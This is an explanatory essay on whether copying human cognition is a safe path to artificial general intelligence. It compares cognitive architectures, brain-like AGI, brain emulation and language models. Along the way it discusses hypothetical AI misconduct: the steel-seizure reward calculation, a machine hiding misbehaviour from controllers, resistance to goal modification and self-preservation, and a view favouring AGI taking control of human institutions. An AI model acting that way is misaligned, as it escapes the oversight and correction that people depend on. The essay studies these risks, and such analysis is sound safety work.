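# Is a human-like mind a safe starting point for artificial general intelligence?

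## What counts as a human-like architecture

A human-like architecture is a design for an artificial mind that is deliberately organised like human cognition. The ambition to build one is as old as AI research. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a machine imitates a person, and in 1961 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon titled their report on an early problem-solving program "GPS, A program that simulates human thought". *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* (Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, 2024) traces the same goal through several of the field's best-funded projects since.

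Early researchers copied people mainly to get a machine to think at all, or to find out how people think. Some researchers now also argue that copying people would be safer, because a machine that thought as they do would be easier to understand and more likely to care about what people care about. Others reply that the human mind is a bad thing to copy, or that nobody could copy it well enough. The two sides often mean different things by "human-like".

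Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can work out and carry out the broad range of tasks that people can, including tasks it was not built for. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of safety proposals, adds that the term does not presume a human-like intelligence. "Human-level" describes how well a system performs and "human-like" describes how it works, so a machine could match people at every task while working nothing like them.

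Alignment means getting a system to pursue what its makers intend. The notes to Brain Inspired's podcast interview *BI 151 Steve Byrnes* (2022) describe safety as AGI not doing something bad, with alignment as one part of it. Safety also includes measures that don't change the system's aims, such as confinement.

A cognitive architecture is the fixed organisation of a mind: its memories, learning rules, attention, drives and the way they interact. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, defines it more narrowly, in engineering terms, as the memories, data formats, processes and interfaces that stay the same whatever the task. Learning adds content to this structure but cannot change it, so someone who learns Portuguese gains knowledge but keeps the same architecture. Researchers use the term loosely, and *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016)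 notes that some surveys include a framework whose makers do not call it a cognitive architecture.

### Four kinds of likeness

The oldest kind is the hand-built model of cognition, in which researchers program a theory of how the parts of thinking fit together. ACT-R is mainly meant to model human behaviour. It keeps its current information in a small fixed set of buffers and applies one if-then rule at a time to change them. Soar is mainly meant to produce capable general agents. It lets many rules fire in parallel to propose and compare possible next steps, and then selects one. Designing for capability can make a system less human-like. Soar, for example, puts no limit on the size of working memory, which Laird points out makes complex agents easier to develop but makes the system less likely to reproduce the way people manage a limited short-term memory.

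Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AGI safety researcher, uses the term "brain-like AGI" for AGI that works on the brain's main learning and planning principles without copying every part. Other authors call a similar idea neuromorphic AGI. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes describes the brain as a combination of large-scale learning algorithms, in regions such as the cortex, and specific evolved reflexes, in older regions such as the brainstem. Nobody has yet built a brain-like AGI, but engineers taking this approach would write the learning algorithms and let the system learn most of what it knows from experience.

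In whole brain emulation, engineers would scan one particular brain in detail and build a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, distinguish this from simulation, which reproduces outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results. They require the copy to stay within the range of what the original might have done, but not to match it moment by moment, since brains are noisy. They think nobody would need to understand how the whole brain produces intelligence, and that a complete inventory of the parts, plus the local rules by which each part changes state, might be enough. Builders of brain-like AGI, by contrast, would not need to scan anyone's brain, but they would need to know which principles matter.

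Large language models (LLMs) get their likeness to humans from their training data. Developers train a neural network to predict human text and then train it further to be useful, and the resulting model writes, explains and argues in recognisably human ways. They do not design its internal structure to match a theory of the mind. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as making generic networks steadily larger and training them on more data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it does not understand how its models do most of what they do. Human-like processes may have formed inside them, but researchers would have to find these by studying the trained network, since nobody designed them in.

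### One shopping bill at three levels

In *Vision*, David Marr (1982) set out a way to say exactly what each kind of likeness copies. A neuroscientist who worked on sight, he held that one can describe any information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves, the algorithm by which it solves it, and the physical implementation that carries the algorithm out. (His own name for the problem level was "computational", which misleads many newcomers.)

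One of Marr's examples was a cash register. Suppose a customer buys milk at 1.80 and bread at 2.45. The problem is addition, and any correct solution must follow its rules, such as that the order of the items doesn't change the total. The University of Edinburgh's teaching page *Marr's Levels of Analysis* describes the algorithm as adding the digits from right to left and carrying when a column goes over nine. The implementation is wires and transistors.

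A shopper who checks the receipt with a pencil solves the same problem by the same algorithm on different hardware. Another shopper might use a different algorithm, rounding the milk up to 2.00, adding the bread and taking off 0.20, and still get 4.25. LLMs have their own methods. According to *Language model mysteries revealed*, researchers who traced a Claude model's internal activity found that it does mental arithmetic along parallel paths. A correct total is therefore weak evidence of how it was calculated. Asking the model to show its working may not help either, because, as Anthropic suggests, the written explanation could be a plausible story rather than a record of the steps.

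The table takes the shopper with the pencil as the original and shows what each kind of copy would share with her.

| Kind of likeness | Problem | Algorithm | Physical implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built model (ACT-R, Soar) | The same: add the bill | A theory of her steps: recall that 8 and 4 make 12, hold the carry | Ordinary computer |
| Brain-like AGI | Depends on what its reward function makes worth doing | Her way of learning to add; the adding itself must be learnt | Ordinary or specialised computer |
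| Whole brain emulation | The same, because the copy includes it | The same, down to her personal bad habits | A software model of her neurons and synapses |
| LLM | Predict text, then satisfy further training | Whatever method training produced | Artificial neurons on computer chips |

Two of these entries need explanation. Brain-like AGI shares the algorithm only indirectly, because it copies people's method of acquiring skills, and two learners with the same method can end up with different skills. The entry on the LLM's problem is odder, because a machine that adds bills correctly seems to be solving an addition problem. Ku and colleagues report an experiment that shows the difference. When GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97 per cent of the time if the answer was 30 and 17 per cent of the time if the answer was 29. This is probably because its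 training rewarded likely text, and the number 30 appears in text more often. Simply counting the letters would not produce such a gap. Later models may well count better, but the experiment still shows that a machine can give human-looking answers when its training has shaped it around another problem.

Marr treated the levels as connected, since the choice of algorithm depends partly on the hardware that runs it. In an earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), he had counted four levels. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on machine consciousness, splits the implementation level into three: the system's internal causal structure, the functions of the living organism, and the organism's coupling to its surroundings. This matters in practice to anyone who wants to copy a brain, because copying "the implementation" could mean copying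 only the wiring or also providing a body and a world for it to act in.

Researchers disagree about how detailed a copy of the brain must be. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a review of how neuroscience might make AI safer, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) doubt that copying the brain at any single level of description will be enough. They expect physically detailed simulation of a whole brain to be many years away and wasteful of computing power. But a copy made only at more abstract levels may miss the details that make people robust in unfamiliar situations, and nobody yet knows which details those are.

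### Can it be done, would it work, would it be safe?

People who argue about human-like AGI often conflate three questions, even though answering one doesn't settle the others: whether anyone can copy human cognition, whether the copy would be competent, and whether it would be safe.

Whole brain emulation shows most clearly that feasibility, competence and safety are separate questions. The engineering might prove impossible, but a successful emulation should be about as competent as the person whose brain was scanned. At first it should also be about as trustworthy, which would depend a good deal on the person. In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy are fairly hopeful about feasibility, because designers of a human-like architecture can borrow mechanisms that already work in the brain. They are less hopeful about competence, since they expect close copies of the human psyche to lose out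 to less human and more efficient designs. On safety, they think only a very exact match would reliably reproduce human values.

A common argument for copying people is that they are the only known example of general intelligence. This argument concerns competence, so a claim about safety needs separate support, such as evidence that the features that make people cooperative would survive the copying. Dietrich and colleagues question whether human intelligence is general at all, since people have failed to solve many ethical, social and political problems despite generations of trying.

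### Why structure and motive can come apart

The safety question is hard partly because a mind's organisation does not determine what the mind wants. In the hand-built architectures ACT-R and Soar, as Laird describes them, working memory holds current goals as data, alongside what the agent perceives. With few exceptions, the fixed machinery responds to the form of those data, not their meaning. A programmer could replace the goal of paying for bread with the goal of stealing it, and the same cycle of matching and selecting rules would still run.

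A designer can also separate drives, which are more basic than momentary goals, from the rest of the architecture. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), which compares several architectures, notes that an experimental version of Soar has used an intrinsic reward, which the system generates for itself by appraising its situation. The standard version has none. Dietrich and colleagues say that in deep learning, the family of methods behind LLMs, the motivation lies entirely outside the system, in the people who train and use it. They complain that writers on AI regularly confuse human intelligence, a set of abilities, with human psychology, which also includes motives and feelings.

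Whole brain emulation would copy human drives along with the rest of the human architecture, but every less complete proposal copies only part of that architecture and might leave the drives out. A reward function is the part of a learning system that scores outcomes and so shapes the system's goals. Engineers could reproduce the brain's methods of learning and planning but write a reward function with nothing in it that corresponds to affection or the wish for approval. Byrnes therefore distinguishes "controlled" AGI, whose makers try to give it motives they have chosen, from "social-instinct" AGI, whose makers try to build in something like the human social drives. The two kinds could share nearly all of their machinery.

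### Two camps and a warning

Supporters of the human-like route propose copying only some features of the human mind. Mineault and colleagues observe that evolution has equipped people to live in societies and restrain one another. They want to identify the mechanisms responsible and reproduce them without human tribalism and errors of judgement. Sotala and Yampolskiy are more guarded. They rank human-like architecture among the promising long-term options, less reliable than a system that learns human values directly but possibly easier to build.

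Some opponents worry that an imperfect copy of the human mind would be unsafe, because even a small departure from the human pattern might yield values that most people would reject. Others object that people themselves have a long record of abusing power. Dietrich and colleagues add the moral objection that a machine with a human-like psychology could suffer. They would have AI complement people by making up for human weaknesses, rather than replicate the human mind.

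Byrnes belongs to neither camp, though readers could easily mistake him for a supporter. He has written at length about how to build safety into brain-like AGI, and he thinks it may be the most plausible route to AGI, given how little of the brain an engineer would need to copy. But an interview with him is titled *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), and his *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* calls the safe use of such a system an open technical problem. Supporters see brain-like AGI as a plan, which people should adopt only if it compares well with the alternatives. Byrnes treats it as a threat that deserves attention once it is likely enough, even if building it would be a bad idea. His argument that brain-like AGI is feasible is therefore a reason to hurry with the safety work.

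## The case for starting from the human mind

Supporters of human-like AGI have four main arguments, and a reader can accept one without the others. First, people are the only known minds that combine general intelligence with cooperation, so engineers could copy whatever makes that combination work. Second, a machine that learned as people do might pick up values that nobody can write down. Third, people have long experience of predicting and raising minds like their own. Fourth, a faithful copy of a decent person ought to be decent. The last argument requires a complete copy of one brain, while the others require only part of the human design.

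### Copying what already works

In their 2024 review, Mineault and colleagues observe that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence and also have properties that safety researchers want. People cope with conditions far outside their experience, explore the world fairly safely, understand what a speaker means and not just what she literally says, and cooperate. These properties come from the brain's architecture and learning algorithms, so engineers might be able to transfer them to a machine.

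Vision gives the clearest example. A change to a photograph that no person would notice can make an image-recognition network label a chihuahua as a microwave, with high confidence. Larger networks and more data had helped by 2024, but much less than researchers had hoped. People still see a dog in the altered picture, so the review proposes finding out how human vision copes with such changes and building the same solution into AI.

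They extend this reasoning to behaviour as a whole. They suppose that only a small share of the possible intelligent systems would act in ways compatible with human life. Each human feature that engineers copy, such as patterns of neural activity, the wiring of the brain or having a body, rules out some of the candidates. They hope that the remaining candidates will be safer, and they say that this premise needs careful examination. It does, because a constraint can rule out many systems without ruling out the dangerous ones. For example, requiring a system to process images as people do would exclude systems that confuse dogs with microwaves, but would still allow systems that see well and don't care whom they hurt.

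Only three of the review's eight proposals aim to simulate the mind as a whole. One would train networks on recordings of brain activity and behaviour, then give them virtual bodies. Another would model a brain from its wiring and the electrical behaviour of its neurons. A third would build better cognitive architectures by using modern machine learning to scale up existing theories of how people think. The other five borrow less from the mind. They would copy the senses, train existing AI on brain data, imitate the course of evolution, infer the brain's reward functions, or use the methods of neuroscience to study AI systems. When the review appeared, none of these approaches had come close to simulating a whole human mind. Researchers had simulated a fruit fly's brain well enough to reproduce feeding and grooming, and most cognitive architectures covered only a few psychological tasks.

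In their review, Mineault and colleagues took a large gap between human and machine performance as a sign that human inductive biases, the built-in assumptions that let people learn from very little data, were worth copying. One of their examples was ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids. Large models have since scored highly on the original ARC puzzles, although their developers did not design them around a theory of the human mind. This weakens the case for copying people to gain competence, but it does not affect the argument about cooperation, which the puzzles do not measure.

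*Position Paper: Bounded Alignment* (2025) draws a more modest conclusion from the premise about humans. It argues that researchers should base their expectations of AGI, and their measures of its safety, on what they know of animal and human intelligence, because no other general intelligence exists. Researchers could follow that advice when judging a machine of any design.

### Values that nobody can write down

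The second argument begins with the failure of explicit rules. Sotala and Yampolskiy report the view that every moral theory philosophers have proposed would have undesirable results if a superintelligent machine carried it out. A machine told to satisfy as many human preferences as possible, for example, might alter people's brains so that they wanted only things that were easy to provide. Each theory seems to leave out something people value, and people often don't know what they value until they see it violated.

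Even a rule that looks complete can rest on ideas that a machine does not share. The survey repeats an example from Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in which a machine accepts that painlessly killing someone who will die within a microsecond anyway is not a crime if it serves some other good. People may find that tolerable because they know how short a microsecond is. A machine that could redefine units of time might decide that a millennium counts as a second, and the rule would then permit almost anything. No one thinks to forbid such a redefinition in advance, because no human has ever been able to make one.

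A machine that learned values from examples would not need a complete rulebook, but any set of examples fits many different rules. A child whose parents scold her for taking her brother's toy and for taking sweets from a shop could conclude that she must never take small things, or never take things while a parent is watching. Most children eventually work out that the objection is to taking what belongs to someone else. Mineault and colleagues suggest that human inductive biases favour reasonable interpretations of limited data, and that basic social biases help people learn proper behaviour from very few examples. A machine with the same biases should tend to draw the same lesson, while one without them might pass every test its makers set and then behave quite differently in a situation the tests left out.

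The survey describes several designs that rely on this idea. Some researchers suggest that neural networks, which have learned to sort things into categories much as people do, could also learn moral principles too complex to state. Others draw on virtue ethics, the tradition in which people become honest or brave through habit and practice. Nobody can define a virtue completely, so each person has to learn it, and a machine that learned in a similar enough way might learn the same virtue.

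Goertzel and Pitt (2012), who were working on the open-source AGI project OpenCog, give more detail about what such a learner would need. Their paper, *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, connects six kinds of human memory with six kinds of ethical understanding. For example, a woman's friend might ask her to lie to his employer. Episodic memory lets her recall a similar lie and how it ended. Sensorimotor memory lets her feel some of her friend's distress by mirroring it. Declarative memory lets her reason about what the employer is entitled to know, and procedural memory gives her a habit of honesty that she may not be able to justify in words. Attentional memory makes her notice that the request raises an ethical question. Intentional memory, which concerns her own goals, helps her decide whether keeping a friend justifies lying.

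Goertzel and Pitt argue that an ethically mature mind, human or artificial, must balance all six kinds. If they are right, a machine with only the declarative kind could recite sound principles and still fail to notice when one applied. Their scheme is a plausible account of what a designer would have to include. But they offer it as a framework, and the OpenCog agents they describe were characters in virtual worlds with fairly simple goals, so the scheme had not yet been tested on serious moral problems.

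Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that human-inspired designs intuitively seem the most capable of learning human values. They think a system that reasons enough like a human might remain relatively safe. Their view depends on how fragile human values are, meaning how much goes wrong when a copy gets a small detail wrong. They also doubt that such values would survive later modification.

### One decision in LIDA

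Some writers have suggested how a human-like machine could take moral concerns into account, using LIDA, a cognitive architecture that Stan Franklin developed from Bernard Baars's global workspace theory. According to that theory, many specialised processes run in the mind at once, outside awareness, and compete for a small conscious "workspace" whose contents become available to all the others. "Conscious" here refers to the workspace's role, and a machine could have such a workspace without feeling anything.

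Suppose a hospital robot with this kind of architecture is carrying a blood sample that the laboratory needs in ten minutes. It turns a corner, and its camera picks up a visitor lying on the floor.

Small programs called attention codelets each search the incoming information for one sort of feature. One responds to the approaching deadline, another to a clear path on the left, and a moral codelet to signs that someone is hurt. Codelets with related findings form coalitions, so "person on the floor" joins "nobody else in the corridor", while "sample due soon" joins "clear path on the left". The coalitions compete, and the strongest one enters the workspace. If the coalition about the injured visitor wins, the rest of the system can act on that information, and the robot stops and calls a nurse.

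The moral coalition's victory could be narrow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the signs of injury have a strength of 6 and the empty corridor adds 3, so the moral coalition has 9. The deadline has a strength of 5 and the clear path adds 3, so the delivery coalition has 8. The moral coalition wins and the visitor gets help. A real system would probably combine strengths in a more complicated way than adding them.

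Over the next month the staff praise the robot whenever a sample arrives on time, and the robot learns from this, so the strength of the deadline rises from 5 to 7. The next time it finds someone on the floor, the delivery coalition has a strength of 10 against the same 9 as before, and the robot steers around the person. The moral codelet detected the injury as it did before, and an engineer who tested it by itself would find no fault. It lost because the outcome depends on the strength of everything else in the competition. The same thing could happen if the hospital gave the robot new delivery skills with their own codelets, or if a trolley half hid the person and the moral codelet responded weakly.

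Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that good behaviour in such a system depends on the right moral coalitions winning every time, which would be very difficult to ensure if the system changed drastically. Engineers could give moral codelets permanent priority, but then the robot would stop for every visitor who sat down to tie a shoelace. To prevent that, they would need rules for which moral concerns deserved priority and when, but they chose a human-like learner because they could not write such rules. Imitating people more closely would not solve the problem either, because people in a hurry also sometimes walk past someone who needs help.

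### Drives that can be satisfied

Jilk, Herd and colleagues (2017) argue in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* that when designers have deliberately copied the essential computations of human cognition, knowledge of how people behave becomes evidence about how the machine will behave. People who study AI often warn against anthropomorphism, the habit of assuming that a machine thinks and feels as a person does, but the paper argues that this warning no longer applies to such designs. They add that no AGI design allows complete verification, so designers give up less than they might think by choosing a human-like one.

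A central proposal in the paper is to build social drives into the system. A drive is a motive that the system has before it has any concepts, as a newborn has hunger. A summary of the paper posted on Hugging Face lists caregiving, affiliation and cooperation among the candidates. The authors think such drives may be essential to intelligence as well as to safety. An infant who likes faces and voices pays attention to people, and through them learns to speak and reason. If a machine depended on social contact in the same way, no one could easily remove its social drives and keep its intelligence.

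The summary also describes rewards that satiate, as eating does. This proposal responds to a well-known thought experiment in which a machine that values paperclips turns everything it can reach into more of them. If the machine's reward levels off, so that the first box of paperclips earns 50 points and each later box earns half as much as the one before, its total after *n* boxes is 100 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ). A machine that earns 10 points for every box, without limit, has a total of 10 × *n*.

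| Boxes made | Reward that levels off | Reward that keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 |
| 2 | 75 | 20 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 100 |
| 1,000 | Almost exactly 100 | 10,000 |

After ten boxes the two machines have nearly equal scores. Each then gets a chance to seize the town's whole steel supply, which would bring its output to 1,000 boxes. If the attempt fails, people will shut the machine down and reset its score to zero. A machine that maximises its expected reward will try if the reward for success, multiplied by the chance of success, is more than its current score. The machine with the growing reward will therefore try if the chance of success is above 1 per cent, because success would raise its score from 100 to 10,000. The machine with the levelling reward will try only if the chance is above about 99.9 per cent, because success would add at most a tenth of a point.

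Satiation appeals to people who worry about machines that seize resources. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a related idea from Carl Shulman, in which a machine gets nearly its maximum reward just for continuing to receive a signal that people can cut off. Such a machine would have little to gain from attacking people, even if it were very sure of winning.

Satiation would not prevent every problem, though. A machine powerful enough to be practically certain of success would still take the steel. Human satiation also wears off, and a machine that expected to be hungry again tomorrow could have a reason to secure its supplies today. Every drive would need a ceiling, because a single drive without one would bring back the original gamble. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that a machine afraid of losing its signal might hide anything its controllers could mistake for misbehaviour. They consider such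 methods worth studying but advise against relying on them alone, particularly for a superintelligent system.

### Bringing up a machine

According to the Hugging Face summary, the paper's third proposal is a good upbringing, with varied and positive human contact and plenty of moral examples. Jilk makes this the centre of his case in a later essay, *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*. He proposes educating and raising an AGI much like a child, in a caring and supportive environment. He admits that much about children's moral development remains unknown, but argues that parents have thousands of years of experience with it and psychologists have a century of research, whereas nobody has experience of moral development in an alien kind of mind. He calls his approach a "devil you know" strategy. He also expects that an AGI raised among people, in human language, would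 be likelier to see itself as continuous with humanity.

Goertzel and Pitt suggest that teachers match the lessons to the machine's stage of development, because a lecture on the nature of justice would mean little to a system that had not yet learned to share. They also suggest that teachers follow their own principles where the machine can see them do so, and explain why they reward or reproach it. In the OpenCog project, Goertzel and Pitt planned to have human players teach game characters in a shared virtual world. The characters' goals would at first be weighted towards winning the teacher's approval, and the characters could also watch how the teacher treated other people and other machines.

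These supporters disagree sharply about what motives a well-raised machine should have. Jilk wants its values to be like human ones: changeable, many-sided and partly impossible to express. He notes that we call a person who pursues one goal obsessively and without mercy a sociopath, and he sees no reason to build a machine like that. Goertzel and Pitt would copy the ways humans understand ethics but not the way humans have goals. They recommend a small set of stable top goals from which the machine would derive its other aims. These top goals would govern much of its activity, but not all of it.

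One reason Goertzel and Pitt give is that human motives depend on a human life. They trace empathy partly to an infant's physical contact with its parents and to the way people match one another's breathing. A mind in a metal body or a text window would have none of this, so copying the human goal system into such a machine would produce something new, with no record of good behaviour. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledge the counterargument that human brains are known to support moderately ethical conduct, while less human designs have no such evidence in their favour. That counterargument is weaker if the evidence comes entirely from brains in human bodies and families.

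Jilk's idea of a good outcome also differs from what many people mean by safety. He thinks that any AGI is probably uncontrollable, and that people can't know what goals a human-like AGI will adopt, any more than parents know what their children will want as adults. He accepts this because he does not expect humanity to survive without help. He cites Martin Hellman's estimate that the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent each year, or 54 per cent by the end of the century. He hopes that a friendly AGI would take control of the weapons, which he says would require some control over human institutions. Readers who think nuclear war is less likely, or who consider the loss of human control a disaster in itself, have much less reason to accept that risk.

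### Can anyone look inside?

A good upbringing would be easier to trust if engineers could check the result by examining the machine's thoughts. Mineault and colleagues claim that cognitive architectures make this easier. Programmers build them from distinct modules with clear interfaces, so they can inspect and verify each module separately and follow the information that passes between modules. For example, a monitor between the module that forms plans and the module that carries them out could block certain commands.

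This claim is largely correct for hand-built systems such as Soar and ACT-R, since a programmer can read the current goal in working memory. But these systems are small compared with a human mind, and Mineault and colleagues themselves say that experts have had to assemble them painstakingly.

The claim is much weaker for brain-like AGI. Such a system would learn most of what it knows, so it would build its own world-model, an internal picture of how things are and what different actions would lead to. A world-model broad enough for general intelligence would be vast and unlabeled. Engineers would know which module contained it, but nothing inside would mark one pattern of activity as "my supervisor" and another as "pretend to agree". The world-model would also keep changing as the system learned, so researchers' map of it might be wrong within months. Today's LLMs are also hard to interpret,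 but their weights normally stay fixed after release, so researchers can at least study the same system for months.

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a system plans to deceive its owner. In a Soar program, she could read the goal. In a brain-like AGI, it would help her to know which module forms plans, because she could record the activity there. But she would still have to work out what that activity meant, which is the problem that people who study LLMs already have.

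Mineault and colleagues have a partial answer. They propose training a model to write theories of cognition as probabilistic programs, whose source code includes chance. Researchers could read such a program, run it forwards to generate behaviour, and run it backwards to explain behaviour. However, the proposal relies on large trained networks to write the programs and allows such networks as components within them, so some of the obscurity would return. Readable parts would not be enough anyway. The hospital robot could still leave the visitor on the floor even if every codelet were legible, because the failure came from the competition between codelets.

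If nobody can reliably read a system's goals, confidence in it must have another basis. In *Two paths forward*, the twelfth post of his series on brain-like AGI, Byrnes describes a "social-instinct" path, in which builders would trust the AGI because of the innate social drives that gave rise to its goals, without needing to know the goals themselves.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues carefully for taking this path seriously. He reasons that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too, and if humans can't, the outlook is bad whatever anyone builds. The argument is persuasive as far as it goes, but it depends heavily on the AGIs being human-like enough. They would need good social motives, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows what code would produce them. In a comment under Jilk's essay, he says that anyone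 who accepts Jilk's view should next work out how human social instincts operate, in enough detail to program them. A co-author of the 2017 paper has come to think its approach is inadequate, partly because those instincts are so hard to reverse-engineer.

### Copying one decent person

Whole brain emulation would avoid this difficulty because nobody would have to program kindness. The scan would capture the person's social drives and the effects of their upbringing along with everything else. By Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for a successful emulation, a copy of a kind and honest person would start out kind and honest almost by definition.

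Emulation is also the only route to AGI that offers a record of conduct from before the machine exists. The builders could choose someone whose friends and colleagues had watched her handle money, anger and temptation for forty years. Mineault and colleagues add that people could apply their ordinary intuitions and existing moral frameworks to an emulated mind, and could work with it naturally. If it went wrong, it might at least do so in human ways, which people have some practice in recognising.

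People disagree about how much of this survives in a partial copy. *Neuromorphic AI*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, ranks neuromorphic AI as less safe than either an emulation or a cleaner design. It argues that the makers of neuromorphic AI copy most of the brain's functions without necessarily understanding them, so they get neither the accurate human values of an emulation nor the theoretical guarantees that a cleaner design might allow. Jilk, Herd and colleagues reject the claim that neuromorphic AGI is more dangerous than the alternatives. The wiki's ranking seems right for a copy that leaves out the social drives, but less obviously right for one that includes them, which is the kind the 2017 proposals are meant to produce.

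Even a complete copy of a person's mind could turn out differently from the person. Mineault and colleagues consider copying an exemplary mind, such as Gandhi's, and warn that the replica might behave in unintended ways if it got some physical detail wrong or received different inputs. Identical twins share their genes and can still lead very different lives. Unlike a twin, an emulation would also begin with the original's memories, but it would run as software, in circumstances no human has experienced. Decades of good conduct in ordinary life are strong evidence that a person will keep behaving well in ordinary life, but weaker evidence that an emulation would behave well in those new circumstances.

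Sotala and Yampolskiy see emulation mainly as a way to gain time. Human minds running on computers, with some enhancement, might reduce the initial advantage of other AGIs while researchers worked on safer designs. They doubt this would be enough, since AGIs would probably outpace emulations in the end, and large numbers of emulations could come under dangerous evolutionary pressures. Emulation also might not arrive before AGI. The research it requires may make this worse, because some of what scientists learn while working toward a complete copy of the brain could help others build an incomplete one sooner. For this reason, Byrnes separates two kinds of brain research in his comment on Jilk's essay. He thinks everyone should support work on human social instincts, but that speeding up human-like AGI by studying the learning algorithms of the neocortex is, with some exceptions, a very bad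 idea.

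## The case for building something unlike a human

Critics of building human-like AI can accept that humans are the only known general intelligences and still think engineers should not copy them. Some object that evolution left people with brains nobody can safely rewrite. Some think useful AI need not resemble a person or any other kind of agent. Others fear that a machine that understands people well would be better at fooling them, or that a human-like machine could suffer. These critics sometimes warn against each other's recommendations.

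### Enlarging a bird

The objection about rewriting comes from *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. In his draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) describes a map of all possible minds, with every human in a tiny circle in one corner, inside a slightly larger circle that holds all biological life. Engineers could build minds from anywhere else on the map, and what people know about each other is no guide to those minds.

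Supporters of human-like AGI could take this map as a reason to stay inside the human circle. Yudkowsky thinks that circle is a poor starting point for a mind that will improve itself. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces this worry to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, and would then leave human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky compares the process to the first nuclear reactor, started in Chicago in 1942. Each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the one before, and 1,200 generations passed in two minutes. The reaction therefore roughly doubled every two minutes, whereas at 0.9994 it would have died away.

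In his view, the human brain is badly suited to such a process. Natural selection did not prepare it to be modified by outside engineers or by its owner, and its parts work together only within narrow limits. He compares upgrading a brain to enlarging a bird. Building a Boeing 747 from scratch is hard. But someone who hoped to avoid the theory of flight by starting from a bird would need a series of changes that turned a small bird into something as large and fast as a 747 and left the animal able to live at every stage. They would then have to make those changes to a real bird without killing it or causing it much distress. Anyone who knew enough to do that could more easily build the aeroplane.

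Yudkowsky made this comparison to criticize a plan to scan a human brain and upgrade the copy until it became superintelligent. It is a weaker objection to brain-like AGI, whose engineers would borrow only the brain's principles, much as an aircraft designer might study wings. But part of the objection still applies, because engineers can't protect a brain-like system's goals during a rewrite if they can't find them.

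Yampolskiy and Fox write in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* that a self-improving machine's safety mechanism should still work after thousands of generations of changes without human involvement. A mechanism that usually preserves the machine's goals through a rewrite would not meet this standard. If each rewrite independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving the goals intact, the chance that they survive 1,000 rewrites is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. After 5,000 rewrites it is below 1 per cent. With a 99.99 per cent chance at each rewrite, the figures are about 90 and 61 per cent.

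A machine with explicit goals could help protect them. Yampolskiy and Fox repeat an example about Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not want to kill anyone and can foresee that the pill would lead him to do so. A machine that could state its goal and predict the effect of a rewrite would reject harmful changes for the same reason.

However, such a machine would protect a mistaken goal just as carefully, and nobody has a complete account of human values to give it. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey summarises a further difficulty, that an agent efficiently pursuing almost any goal will find extra resources and its own survival useful. This worry applies most directly to the clean, goal-directed design that Yudkowsky prefers. It makes Jilk's preference for a machine with changeable, many-sided values look more reasonable, although those values could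 also change for the worse.

Yampolskiy and Fox concede that human-like morality, backed by law and trade, may be enough while machines are near the human level and have human-like minds and motives. They object to relying on it once a machine no longer needs anything from people.

Supporters of the human-like route also have a reply about prediction, which draws on the usual warning about anthropomorphism. In the summary of his talk *Minds Like Ours*, the roboticist and AI researcher Murray Shanahan accepts that an AI engineered from first principles would reach its goals in ways that are hard to predict, and therefore hard to control, especially if it could modify its own design. He presents a human-like AI as the alternative.

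Yudkowsky would answer that engineers need to predict the behaviour only of the system they build, not of every possible system. A civil engineer who promises that a bridge will carry 30-ton vehicles has chosen a design whose strength she can calculate, and added a safety margin. This is a good answer for bridges, where everyone knows the load and what failure looks like. It is less convincing for AGI, which people want largely because it would find solutions that its makers had not thought of.

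The case for building something unlike a human also depends on a design that engineers understand. Yudkowsky complained in 2006 that neural networks were opaque, and warned that the field might end up with powerful, mature methods that nobody could make safe without starting again. The most capable AI systems today are large neural networks. An engineer who rejects the human-like route is therefore unlikely to get a transparent mind with explicit goals instead, and the fair comparison is often between two opaque systems. Yudkowsky did not claim to be fully confident that his route was easier or safer than enhancing human intelligence. He wrote that he would change jobs if some method of enhancement turned out to be easier and safer.

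### Can anyone prove that an AGI is safe?

Yampolskiy and Fox would like each generation of a self-improving machine to produce a proof of its own safety that outsiders could check. If only a design unlike a human mind could meet that standard, that would be a strong reason to prefer one. But Jilk, Herd and colleagues hold that no AGI design, human-like or not, allows complete verification.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, gives this claim some support. It implies that no procedure can always determine whether an arbitrary program does a given thing, even something as simple as multiplication. For example, no checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it would ever open a certain valve in a chemical plant. If such a checker existed, someone could use it to find out whether any program unrelated to the valve ever finishes. They would write a second program that runs the first and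 opens the valve if the first finishes, then run the checker on the second program. But Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can determine whether a program finishes for every program.

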